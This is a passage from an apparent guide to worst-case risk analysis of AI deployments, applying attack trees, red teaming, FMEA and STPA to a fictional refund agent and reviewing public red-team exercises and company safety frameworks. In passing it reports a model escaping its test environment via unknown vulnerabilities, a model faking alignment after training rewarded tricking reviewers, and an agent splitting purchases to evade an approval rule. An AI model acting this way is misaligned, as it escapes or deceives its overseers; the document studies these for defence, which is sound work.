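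Drawing the tree also shows where existing safeguards apply. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which analyses a healthcare system, attaches each defence to the precondition or attack step it disrupts. On the refund tree, the next-day review belongs only under the third condition. A daily payment cap would belong under the second. It would stop a flood of false claims, but the patient fraudsters who take £10,000 a day would probably stay below it and still pass £1 million after 100 days.

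Van hamme and colleagues applied their method to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, in an imagined deployment where a developer uses it to help run a booking business. In one case, giving the agent read-only access to the database lowered the risk rating from high to moderate because it removed an AND condition, and blocking any one AND condition is enough to stop a route. In another, isolating the agent from the network left the rating unchanged because it blocked only one OR branch, and the adversary had other ways to get the data out.

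They also found a serious case with no adversary. After a routine request from the developer, the agent could write a faulty database command that changes far too many records and triggers wrong refunds. They conclude that teams should assess accidents as rigorously as attacks when an agent can act without approval.

Van hamme and colleagues rate likelihood as soon as they have drawn the tree. They take the highest rating among alternatives, since an attacker will choose the easiest, and the lowest rating among conditions that must all hold. If three safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, this method puts the chance that all three fail at 1 in 100, which is the highest it could be. The chance would be 1 in a million if the failures were independent.

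The rule for alternatives, by contrast, underestimates risk. If an attacker has ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, the rule gives the highest single rating, 10%, but the chance that at least one works is about 65%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may have this problem when several moderate routes interact, and they recommend looking at all the routes as well as the easiest one. A team that wants to leave likelihood until later can mark each condition true, false or unknown instead of rating it.

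### The assumption behind the £1 million ceiling

The earlier figure of £1 million for a normal day left out a term. Written out in full, the calculation is:

largest daily loss = requests × refunds per request × largest refund

5,000 × 1 × £200 = £1 million

The description of the deployment doesn't limit the agent to one refund per request. People assume that limit because a human clerk would normally pay a claim once. If the payment system accepts every payment the agent orders, the £1 million ceiling is wrong. With five refunds per request, the deployment could lose £5 million a day. If requests arrived evenly around the clock, losses would pass £1 million in less than five hours, so the third condition in the tree would no longer require the losses to go unnoticed for a full day.

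The other two terms need the same check. The 5,000 is the usual number of requests, not a maximum. The £200 is a limit if the payment system refuses anything larger. If it appears only in the agent's instructions, a single wrong payment could exceed £1 million.

An ordinary test could easily miss this, because a tester who submits a claim and receives one refund sees what they expected. An adversary would ask what happens on the second attempt. For each number in a worst-case calculation, the team should record what enforces it. If they can't identify anything that does, they should treat the quantity as unlimited until an engineer has checked.

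### How powerful an adversary to assume

Critics can object that a sufficiently powerful adversary defeats any safeguard, so every analysis must conclude that the deployment will fail. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) comes close to this view when it argues that a highly capable AI system with the wrong objectives would search for edge cases, "effectively turning every deployment into a worst-case scenario".

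An adversary without limits does make the analysis useless, because a careless design and a careful one both fail. A refund desk staffed by human clerks would fail too. The reply is to limit the adversary's powers and write the limits down. For the refund agent, the team might assume that:

- the adversary controls up to 10,000 customer accounts and can send any message
- the adversary can get the model to produce any output
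- one employee may be helping
- nobody can change the payment system's code or the database's access rules.

The second assumption, that the adversary has full control of the model, is deliberately harsh. Van hamme and colleagues argue that existing defences make it less likely that an outsider can slip instructions to an agent but cannot rule it out, so the damage depends on what the agent has permission to do. The assumption also spares the team from having to predict the model's behaviour. The analysis is still useful because it gives different results for designs with different permissions.

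*The Alignment Trap* most strongly challenges the last assumption, that the agent cannot get past the software around it. The OpenAI model that left its test environment used vulnerabilities that nobody had known about, so this assumption needs evidence when a very capable agent can run its own code. It is easier to defend for a refund agent that can only look up orders, send messages and request payments. Because the assumption is written down, a reader who disagrees can change that line and work through the tree again.

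### Testing the running system

A tree shows that a route would work if certain conditions held. To find out whether the agent will approve an unjustified claim, somebody has to submit one. This is red teaming, in which people attack a running system to discover how it fails. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes red-team exercises as "dynamic, adversarial, and interactive", in contrast to benchmarks, which are easy to repeat and allow comparisons between models.

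In structured red teaming, the testers have a specific target, and their results fill in branches of an existing tree. The retailer could give them a copy of the refund agent with fictional customers and ask them to obtain one refund that the rules forbid. They don't need to cause a £1 million loss, because engineers can check the other two conditions by reading the payment settings and the review schedule. In open-ended red teaming, the testers have no list of targets and look for harmful behaviour that nobody has thought of. Their findings can show that the team needs another tree.

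One forbidden refund in these tests proves that the route exists, while many failed attempts suggest only that it rarely works. If 300 attempts all fail, the testers can be 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. But a success rate just under 1% would still give fraudsters nearly 50 false refunds in a day of 5,000 requests, and they may try something the testers did not.

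### The public exercises of 2024

AI companies do much of their red teaming in private, with their own staff. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three attempts in late 2024 to involve the public. They wanted to address the criticisms that in-house teams are too uniform and favour the developer's own categories of harm, and that popular lists of AI risks are too general for testers to use.

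The first exercise was part of a pilot called ARIA, run by the US standards agency NIST. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make factual errors, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, which also included model testing and field testing. NIST (2025) concluded that evaluators could combine evidence from all three kinds of test, but the pilot did not establish whether the applications became any safer.

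The second took place in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a security conference in Virginia, with red teamers drawn from the 30 highest scorers in the first. Two teams attacked systems from four owners, using six risk categories from NIST's own profile of generative AI risks, and also judged whether the categories were useful. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, citing WIRED, says that participants found 139 ways around the systems' safeguards and that some of the categories were too vague to use in practice. The organisers never published the full report, reportedly to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how serious the 139 findings were or how many attempts they took.

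In the third, Singapore's media and technology regulator looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues say the results supplied data for new benchmarks.

The complaint about vague categories applies to any team that borrows its list of outcomes, because a tester given only the heading "data privacy" has to guess what counts as a failure. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), based on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, asks who should decide what belongs on the list. If only the retailer decides, the list may never include wrongly refusing a customer as a failure.

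### What AI companies commit to

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that many AI developers' safety frameworks describe threat modelling and red teaming. Far fewer include a commitment to look for risks outside the categories already listed. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI graded 12 companies, and all scored between 0% and 10% for open-ended red teaming, where 0% means that a framework does not mention the practice and 10% that it barely does. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA that it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process for finding them or committed to using red-team findings to update its risk models. A tester could therefore discover a new route without anyone having to add it to the analysis.

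The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists earlier scores on the same subject of 3% for OpenAI and 0% for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

SaferAI graded companies' written frameworks, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests. Anthropic had described open-ended red teaming in research published in 2022, but SaferAI gave no credit for work outside a company's framework, because outsiders can't tell whether that work has continued. SaferAI also assessed only whether a commitment existed, not whether the company carried it out well.

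The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to June 2026, describes each company's approach to unknown risks but doesn't score it separately. It found no measures in Anthropic's two frameworks for identifying new kinds of risk before deployment, although Anthropic uses literature reviews, expert consultation and monitoring. OpenAI's framework mentions red teaming and bug bounties for finding unknown vulnerabilities, but it dates from April 2025, before the 3% score, so this is not a new commitment. Google DeepMind promises to keep considering whether other areas of risk exist. Meta has the most developed written process. It holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, requires a causal pathway for each, and designs tests for the ones it finds. xAI has no explicit process, and the index lists no published framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba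 or Mistral.

The index follows SaferAI's structure, so it is not an independent check on the earlier grades. Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the approach penalises open models, whose users decide how to adapt and deploy them. Whether or not Mistral's grade is fair, this is a good reason for the retailer to run its own search, because a model's developer cannot know that the retailer's payment system will refund the same order twice.

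The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now calls for companies that sign it to include open-ended testing in their evaluations, with the aim of finding unexpected behaviour. This standard covers the developers of the most advanced models but not the businesses that deploy them.

### When to stop searching

A team can always think of one more way to phrase a false claim. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can list every harm an AI system might cause, and proposes bottleneck analysis as one way to make the problem manageable. For the refund agent, this means looking for steps that many routes share. Every wrong refund has to pass through the payment system, however the customer worded the request. Once the team knows which refunds the payment system will refuse, testing another hundred wordings will barely change its estimate of the largest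 loss.

The team can stop working on an outcome when every branch of its tree ends in either something an engineer has checked or a written assumption, and when new ideas keep leading to conditions already in the tree. If the retailer runs out of time first, it should mark the unfinished branches as unknown, because treating them as safe would reward the team for searching less.

Even a finished tree is limited by what the analyst knows and the catalogues of attacks they consult. Van hamme and colleagues admit this about their own trees, but note that when a new technique appears, the analyst can see which branches it affects. Barrett and colleagues recommend revisiting misuse cases at major milestones or once a year, whichever comes first. For the retailer, milestones should include any change to the model or its permissions and the discovery of a refund that nobody can explain.

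## Failure mode and effects analysis of an AI system

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team starts from the system's parts, so the analysis includes dull components that nobody would have thought of attacking. An attack tree can omit these components because it covers only the parts on a path to a loss the team already fears.

### Filling in the worksheet

The team starts by writing down what each part of the system is for, because a failure mode is a specific way in which a part can fail to do its job. For each failure mode, the team then records the effect, the cause and any existing controls that would prevent or catch it.

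The same event can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on where in the causal chain the analyst is looking, as Barsalou (2022) notes in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*. If the refund agent's language model misreads an account number, the misreading is a failure mode of the model and a cause of failure in the payment tool. Unless the team agrees on which level it is analyzing, one problem can appear in three rows of the worksheet with three sets of scores.

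The team then rates each row from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity runs from an effect that nobody notices to one that endangers a person without warning. Occurrence is how often the cause arises. Detection is how hard the failure is to catch, so a failure that existing checks would almost certainly miss gets a 10.

People easily reverse the detection scale. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applies FMEA to image generators, gives higher scores to failures that are less likely to be detected, while *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) prints the scale in the opposite order. The reversed scale would give the lowest scores to the failures that are hardest to detect.

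Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity (S) × occurrence (O) × detection (D)

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and teams traditionally deal with the highest numbers first. Here are five rows for the refund agent, with invented ratings:

| Part and its job | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing control | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
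| Payment tool: refund the account that paid | Refund sent to the wrong account | Customer waits, retailer may pay twice | Agent copies an account number from a message | Customer writes again | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 |
| Customer database: supply the right order | Another customer's address disclosed | A violent former partner finds someone in hiding | Agent does not check who is writing | Next-day review of 2% of cases | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
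| Prompt: state the refund policy | Genuine claims refused | Customers go unpaid | Rule about frequent claimants is too broad | Next-day review of 2% of cases | 5 | 7 | 8 | 280 |
| Language model: judge each claim | False claim approved | Retailer loses up to £200 | Persuasive wording | Next-day review of 2% of cases | 3 | 8 | 9 | 216 |
| Payment tool: pay once | Same refund paid repeatedly | Retailer loses many times the price | Connection drops before confirmation | Monthly check of the accounts | 7 | 3 | 6 | 126 |

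### Why the product misleads

The first two rows both score 100. The retailer can correct a misdirected refund by apologising and paying again, but the disclosed address could get someone killed. Both rank below a false claim that costs at most £200.

Multiplying the ratings is a deeper problem than the ratings themselves. According to Quality Digest, ratings like these are ordinal, which means they rank categories without fixing the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. Addition requires equal steps between the numbers, and multiplication also requires a true zero.

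The ranking therefore depends on arbitrary labels and can change even if the refund agent stays the same. If the retailer calls its worst severity category 12 instead of 10, the categories stay in the same order, but the address row scores 12 × 2 × 5 = 120 and moves ahead of the misdirected refund. If the retailer instead leaves severity alone and adds 1 to every occurrence rating from 5 upwards, the occurrence ratings also stay in the same order, but the misdirected refund scores 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 and moves ahead of the address row.

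Ties are also common, because the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different products. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) describes the method as well documented and easy to apply, but "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". Some organisations multiply only severity and occurrence, which has the same mathematical fault and ignores detection.

### The Action Priority table

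In June 2019, the Automotive Industry Action Group and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook, which AIAG (2019) described as the first international guide to the method. Before then, suppliers to American and German carmakers had to follow different manuals. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) lists the handbook's changes, which include replacing the RPN with a rating called Action Priority.

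An analyst looks up the severity, occurrence and detection ratings in a table and reads off High, Medium or Low, without any arithmetic. The table gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection. For a High row, the team must improve the controls or record a strong reason why the existing ones are enough. For a Medium row, the team should do one or the other. A Low row requires no action.

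Action Priority separates the two rows that scored 100. The misdirected refund (5, 5, 4) is Low and the disclosed address (10, 2, 5) is Medium. The other three rows are also Medium.

The address row's detection rating of 5 is too low, though. The team might have chosen it because a reviewer who opened the case would see the problem at once, but reviewers open only 2% of cases. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) assigns the worst detection rating to any failure with more than a 20% chance of going unnoticed. Changing the address row's rating to 10 raises its RPN to 200 and its Action Priority to High, the only High on the worksheet. Correcting the other two rows that rely on the same review raises their RPNs to 350 and 240 but leaves their Action Priority at Medium, so a team ranking by RPN would still put the address third.

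Barsalou compared the two systems on 10,000 simulated combinations of ratings. The table marked 3,199 of them High, and 249 of those had an RPN below 100, which some practitioners use as the threshold for acting. The simulation spread the ratings evenly across the scales, so the proportion in real worksheets could be quite different.

The Action Priority table still has a weakness when used for worst-case analysis: an occurrence rating of 1 makes any row Low priority, however severe the effect. A team can therefore ignore a catastrophic failure based on a guess that it is nearly impossible.

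A low occurrence rating can also hide many failures. The medical scale puts anything that happens less than 0.01% of the time in its lowest category. At 5,000 requests a day, a failure rate of 0.01% means one failure every two days, so a retailer using that scale could disclose nearly 180 addresses a year and still rate the problem Low.

According to Quality Digest (2020), the older approach required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. The retailer should keep that rule alongside the Action Priority table and convert every occurrence rating into an expected number of failures a year.

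### Acting and scoring again

For each row that needs work, the team names someone to make the change and sets a date. Once the change is in place, the team rates the row again. Better controls usually reduce occurrence or make a failure easier to detect, but they rarely reduce severity, because a failure that gets through still does as much harm. Barsalou describes a university that used FMEA to plan student housing and rated high renovation costs at 7 for severity. The rating fell to 3 only after the university changed the design to use interior rooms with layouts that were easy to alter.

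The retailer has a similar choice. If its engineers restrict the agent to the records of the customer who has logged in, disclosures should become rarer. But severity stays at 10, because a former partner who knows the customer's password can still log in and get the address. The engineers could also remove addresses from the records the agent can read, so that it cannot reveal them. The agent could still decide many claims from a delivery confirmation.

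New scores need supporting evidence. Oancea, Ionescu and colleagues (2026), in *An Intelligent Framework for Implementing AIAG–VDA FMEA and Action Priority (AP) Assessment*, applied the 2019 method to a laser-cutting process, with a language model helping to produce the worksheets. Before the improvements, 4% of the failure modes were rated High, 29% Medium and 67% Low; afterwards, all were rated Low. The researchers attribute this to changes on the production line, such as standard cutting settings and better inspection. But the percentages count ratings, not faulty parts, and a team that has just finished its improvements has an incentive to rate them favorably. Before lowering the score, the retailer could test the new database rule by trying to obtain a fictional customer's address.

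### What changes when the system uses AI

Engineers can usually agree on the parts of a pump, but *Beyond the ML Model* found that deciding what to include in an analysis of a machine-learning system was "a non-trivial task". The paper used interviews with specialists and workshops with artists to settle on three scopes along the development process. For a refund agent, the parts include the prompt, the tools, and the data and training steps that produced the model.

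Touzet and colleagues give an example in which the part analysed is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that adjusts a model according to people's judgements of its answers. The failure mode is that the model only appears to share its developers' goals. The cause is that training rewarded answers that tricked the reviewers, and the effect is harmful action that nobody requested. Touzet and colleagues rate severity as catastrophic and occurrence as "low but non-zero". This entry is a useful way to record the concern, but the "low" rating is not based on any record of failures. Detection is also hard to rate, because a model with this fault has already passed human review.

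AI failures are also a matter of degree. A fuse has either blown or not, but a refund agent that wrongly pays 1% of requests may be performing as its owner expected. The team has to decide what error rate counts as a failure, and may need different limits for different groups of customers, because an average error rate of 1% could hide a much higher rate of wrong refusals among people who write in their second language.

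The severity of an error depends on its context. Approving a single false claim has a severity of about 3. If fraudsters share a wording that always gets false claims approved, the same error could cost £1 million before anyone reviews a case. The retailer should give the shared wording its own row, with a severity of perhaps 8, instead of averaging the two severities.

Occurrence is the hardest rating to support, because AI agents have little failure history. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* recommends assuming that a model is vulnerable and unreliable if its robustness is unknown. The retailer could follow this advice by giving every failure that starts in the language model a 10 for occurrence. Severity would then largely determine the ranking, which suits worst-case analysis. However, many rows would be rated High, making the worksheet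 less useful for deciding where to spend a limited budget.

### FMEA for the training process

A group led by the self-driving vehicle company Torc Robotics has adapted FMEA to machine learning by treating model development like a manufacturing process. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert et al., 2025) divides that process into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the finished model. The group reasons that a sound process should produce a sound model, even if engineers cannot fully explain the model's decisions.

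A free worksheet comes with failure modes, causes and good practice already filled in for each step. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help a team think of more failure modes. For example, poor handling of missing values at the data-cleaning step can bias the model, and the worksheet suggests a standard cleaning procedure as the control. The worksheet keeps the usual three ratings and the RPN, so it still has the problem of multiplying ranks.

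The main benefit is a more precise diagnosis. In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, one of the developers describes analyses that just recommend better training data when a model performs badly. Going through the process step by step might show that the data was adequate but systematically mislabelled. Collecting more data with the same labelling instructions would then repeat the mistake.

A retailer that buys its model can't inspect most of the eleven steps, but it can use the rows on deployment, validation and monitoring. One row covers unrepresentative test sets, which give false confidence. The retailer would have this problem if it tested the refund agent only on old claims written for human clerks, because none of those customers were trying to manipulate a language model. Another row covers having no way to return to an earlier version. The retailer would need to do this if a model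 update suddenly increased wrong refunds.

Schmitt and colleagues do not claim that their method is sufficient on its own, and at the Torc event a safety assessor said that using it without a separate hazard analysis would be a problem. The 2025 version was largely conceptual. A follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), adds a "Step Zero" for defining the problem and analysing hazards across the whole system, and a step for constructing the correct answers or rewards used in training. It also adds rating criteria written for machine learning, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous. The paper illustrates the additions with an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot. These applications show that engineers can use the method, but not that it finds more real hazards than another method would.

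### When safe agents form an unsafe group

Suppose the retailer replaces its refund agent with three agents, which read claims, check them against the policy and make payments. Testing each one separately would not show that the group is safe. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describe six failure modes that can arise even when one organisation controls all the agents:

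- **Cascading reliability failures:** one agent makes an error and others build on it. In their example, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000, and other agents order materials, reschedule the factory and book trucks to match.
- **Communication failures:** agents interpret the same message differently. An electricity agent calls a damaged substation "stable", and a publicity agent tells residents they can use power normally, which causes a second blackout.
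- **Monoculture collapse:** agents built on the same or similar models share the same blind spots.
- **Conformity bias:** agents reinforce a mistaken view because others have already agreed with it.
- **Deficient theory of mind:** an agent fails to allow for what other agents know or are about to do. One agent orders extra stock to meet a surge in demand while another raises prices so far that the demand disappears.
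- **Mixed motives:** agents pursue separate targets that conflict. An inventory agent splits a large order into purchases of $9,999 to avoid a rule that anything over $10,000 needs approval.

An agent can pass every test on its own and still make a group of agents unsafe, because its safety may depend on its inputs. For example, the payment agent may correctly pay every claim marked "approved". If the policy agent uses that word for claims that still need evidence, the payment agent will send money too early, even if both agents meet their own standards.

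Adding agents as checkers may also provide less protection than it seems. Suppose two agents each miss 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, about 2.5 of every 1,000 false claims will get past both. If both use the same model and miss exactly the same claims, 50 will. A reviewer who sees the two agents agree might be reassured. Reid and colleagues accept that several agents can sometimes correct one another, for example by voting, but this helps less when the agents tend to make the same errors.

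The retailer can include some of these problems in the FMEA by treating each handover between agents as a part. One handover might need to pass on a final decision, the amount and any missing evidence. "Provisional approval read as final" then gets its own row as a failure mode. The team still has to rate its severity, because Reid and colleagues left that to the organisations using the agents. They also focus more on unreliable agents than on deceptive ones, and they don't claim their list is complete.

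### What the worksheet covers and what it misses

FMEA is useful in worst-case work because the team has to consider every part it has listed. An empty row is easy to see, whereas a missing branch of an attack tree may not be. The worksheet also gives an auditor specific ratings to challenge, such as the 5 for detecting a disclosed address. If each row records who chose the rating, what evidence they used and when they last revised it, a later team can tell which judgements a new model has made obsolete.

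The team can compare the "effect" column with its earlier list of worst outcomes. It should add any severe effect missing from the list. If an outcome on the list appears in no row, the team may have overlooked a part, or the outcome may not come from the failure of any single part.

The £1 million fraud requires all three conditions in its attack tree, so no single failure can cause it. The worksheet has a row for approving a false claim, and the team can add one for a shared wording. But the missing payment limit has no row because it isn't a part, and next-day review doesn't count as a failure because the staff are doing exactly what the retailer asked. If the team rates each row separately, it can miss the combination that makes the loss so large.

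Barsalou acknowledges that FMEA is weak at analyzing failures that involve several events at once. CSIRO adds that FMEA can miss complex failures of a whole system and that its quality depends on the team's expertise. The retailer can reduce the problem by listing protective functions that should exist, such as "limit total daily refunds", even when no part performs them. It should also check its severe rows against the attack tree to see which failures an adversary could combine.

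Some harmful outcomes will still not fit naturally into the worksheet. When the agent follows its rule and refuses the residents of the block of flats, every component has worked as designed. A team can call the rule itself a failure, but only after someone has noticed the harm. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) handles such cases more directly, because it examines unsafe commands whether or not a part has failed.

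## System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) of an AI system

STPA looks for accidents that can happen when every part of a system is working, as well as those that begin with a broken part. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the standard guide to the method, gives the example of car ferries in Washington state that came to a standstill because rental cars could not drive off them, although the ferries, the cars and the cars' anti-theft devices were all working properly. A local rental company had fitted the devices, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as a parked car does on a ferry.

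Software causes more serious accidents in the same way. The Mars Polar Lander had to shut down its descent engines as soon as it landed. Sensors on its legs were known to give false signals as the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

STPA rests on an accident model that Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s, in which accidents come from inadequate control. "Control" covers anything that keeps a system within safe limits, including software, staff procedures, management and regulation. Analysts first define the losses and hazards, then diagram who commands what, look for commands that could be unsafe, and work out why someone might give them.

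### Step 1: losses and hazards

The team already has a list of the worst outcomes. For this example it keeps three losses and links each to a hazard:

| Loss | Hazard |
|---|---|
| L1: The retailer loses money to false claims | H1: The deployment pays refunds that the retailer does not owe |
| L2: A customer comes to physical harm | H2: The deployment discloses a customer's details to someone else |
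| L3: Customers with genuine claims lose their money | H3: The deployment leaves genuine claims unpaid |

Leveson and Thomas's definition of a hazard assumes "worst-case environmental conditions". In their example, a release of radioactive material from a power plant is a hazard even if the wind is blowing away from the nearest city, because the plant's operators can control the release but not the wind.

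Almost any state could lead to a loss if outside conditions were bad enough, so the definition of a hazard needs a limit. Leveson and Thomas exclude states that the system must be in to do its work, such as an aircraft being in flight. The retailer must hold addresses to deliver parcels, so holding them is not a hazard, but disclosing them to the wrong person is. The definition does not specify how hostile outside conditions may be, so the team should reuse the limits on the adversary that it wrote down in the adversarial phase.

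The team then reverses each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the deployment must not pay refunds that the retailer does not owe". It also writes a second constraint for when the first one fails, such as "if the deployment pays such refunds, someone must find out and stop further payments". The second constraint is particularly important for the refund agent because nobody can guarantee that a language model will never approve a false claim.

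### Step 2: the control structure

A control structure is a diagram in which commands run down from those with authority and feedback runs back up. Anyone or anything that gives commands is a controller. Each controller bases its commands on a process model, which is its picture of what is happening and is called a mental model when the controller is a person.

A sensible person can cause damage when feedback is missing. Leveson and Thomas describe a university flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator's software did not reproduce this movement, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. The best solution was to add the missing movement, rather than buy stronger pedals or retrain the pilots.

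The refund agent's control structure has four levels. Assume that only the manager can suspend the agent:

| Level | Commands | Feedback and other information |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Sets the refund policy and the £200 limit, and suspends or restarts the agent | Review report on the previous day, monthly accounts |
| Review staff | None | 2% of the previous day's cases |
| Refund agent | Tells the payment system to issue refunds | Customers' messages, order records, payment confirmations |
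| Payment system | Moves the money | Responses from the bank |

The review staff give no commands, so they are part of the manager's feedback rather than a layer of control. The agent acts on the payment system with nobody in between. The reviewers are the first people to see evidence of a fraud, but they cannot stop the agent. The manager can stop it but has no up-to-date information. The payment system records every refund as it happens, but nobody sends those records to the manager until the end of the month. Leveson and Thomas note that simply drawing the diagram can expose mismatches like these between information and authority.

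Customers are outside the system. They influence the agent through their messages but have no authority over it, so the diagram shows those messages as information. The agent may not distinguish a customer's message from the manager's policy in this way, because it receives both as text. A control structure shows who is supposed to have authority, without assuming that anyone obeys.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

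The team takes each command in turn and looks for situations in which it would lead to a hazard. A command can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for "issue refund", which the agent gives, and "suspend the agent", which the manager gives:

| Way of being unsafe | Issue refund | Suspend the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not issue a refund when a thief has taken the customer's parcel (H3) | The manager does not suspend the agent while it is paying false claims (H1) |
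| Given | The agent issues a refund when the retailer has already refunded the order (H1) | The manager suspends the agent when no clerks are available to handle genuine claims (H3) |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent issues a refund before checking whether an earlier payment went through (H1) | The manager suspends the agent a day after it begins paying false claims (H1) |
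| Stopped too soon or applied for too long | Does not apply, because each refund is a single event | The manager restarts the agent before engineers have fixed the fault (H1), or keeps it suspended long after they have (H3) |

The first entry includes the residents of the block of flats. The team can find that entry without deciding whether the agent, the policy or anything else has failed.

Each entry lists the controller, the command, how the command is unsafe, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. The circumstances must describe the actual situation, not the controller's beliefs about it. "The manager does not suspend the agent because the reports look normal" would be a mistake at this step because it gives a cause, which belongs in step 4.

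The team also keeps an entry when a safeguard against it already exists. For example, "the agent issues a refund when the retailer has already refunded the order" stays in the table even if engineers program the payment system to reject second refunds, because the safeguard might not work. Leveson and Thomas justify this by calling STPA "a worst-case analysis method".

They also say that the four categories are provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command fits into one of them. A team can still miss some of the circumstances that make a command unsafe. For example, a team thinking about fraud could easily overlook an honest customer whose lost parcel arrives the day after the refund.

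### Step 4: a loss scenario

A loss scenario explains why an unsafe command might occur, or why a safe one might not work. Newcomers often get stuck here, and Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a formal structure to help them. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, summarise its four groups of causes. Applied to the manager's failure to stop false payments in time, they are:

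- The manager has accurate information but makes the wrong decision, perhaps because suspending the agent would leave thousands of customers waiting.
- The manager's information is wrong, late or missing.
- The manager gives the command, but a software fault prevents it from reaching the agent.
- The command reaches the agent, but money keeps leaving because the payment system has a queue of approved refunds.

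The second group fits the refund agent best. Suppose requests arrive evenly at about 208 an hour, and at 10 a.m. on Tuesday someone publishes wording that gets any claim approved. In the worst case, every request from then on is a false claim for £200, and the agent pays out about £42,000 an hour.

At 10.30 the manager reads the review of Monday's cases. Staff checked 100 of them and found one wrong payment, which is normal. The manager concludes that the agent is working well and leaves it running.

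On Wednesday morning the staff review a sample of Tuesday's cases and find that more than half are false claims. They tell the manager, who suspends the agent at 11 a.m. By then it has been paying false claims for 25 hours and the retailer has lost about £1.04 million.

The agent misjudged the claims, but the review process worked as designed. The report was accurate and on time, and the manager read it correctly. However, on Tuesday morning it described a day that had ended more than ten hours earlier. Reviewing 10% of cases instead of 2% would have given the manager a more precise picture of Monday but would not have reduced the loss.

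The payment system already has the more recent information the manager needs. Even if the agent approved every ordinary request, it would pay out about £6,250 an hour, assuming an average refund of £30. An alarm set at £15,000 in any hour would sound about 15 minutes after the flood began. If the manager suspended the agent within an hour of the start, the loss would be about £42,000. The alarm would not catch the patient fraudsters who take £10,000 a day, because they add only about £400 to each hour's total.

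The team then has to analyse the alarm itself. If thousands of customers returned a faulty product on the same day, the alarm would sound, and a manager who suspended the agent would leave genuine claims unpaid. If the alarm sounded at 3 a.m., there might be nobody awake to respond. An automatic cap on payments would solve the second problem but make the first harder, because no person would decide whether to stop.

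### Turning the findings into rules

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts these steps to an AI agent that manages a calendar. In the paper's example, a user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals the reason. This happens even though nobody attacks the agent and the calendar and email tools both work.

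The analysis starts with what each affected person values, such as privacy, and defines a corresponding loss. It then derives requirements from the losses and uses those requirements to derive rules that software outside the model can enforce. Some rules forbid an action, such as putting private data in an email to someone not entitled to it. Others require an action, allow it without confirmation, or make the agent ask the user first.

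To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of the agent's tools and had a program check every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks when the rules were absent but none when they were in place, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is strong evidence that the rules are consistent with one another, but the program checked a model, not a working agent. The rules also depend on someone labelling the data correctly, since they would not stop the agent from leaking a private appointment labelled as public.

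The retailer could turn some of its unsafe control actions into rules of this kind. For example, the payment system can check whether it has already refunded an order and block a second refund. But it can't check whether a customer is lying about a missing parcel, so the retailer has to limit the damage from false claims with caps and timely feedback.

### An analysis of an internal research agent

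*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* applies the method to an AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company. The agent can read and change sensitive code, and the company does not know whether it can trust the agent. The analysis lists 18 hazards and six losses to the company, including stolen intellectual property and lower research productivity. It then examines one hazard in detail, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company, and develops loss scenarios for four unsafe control actions.

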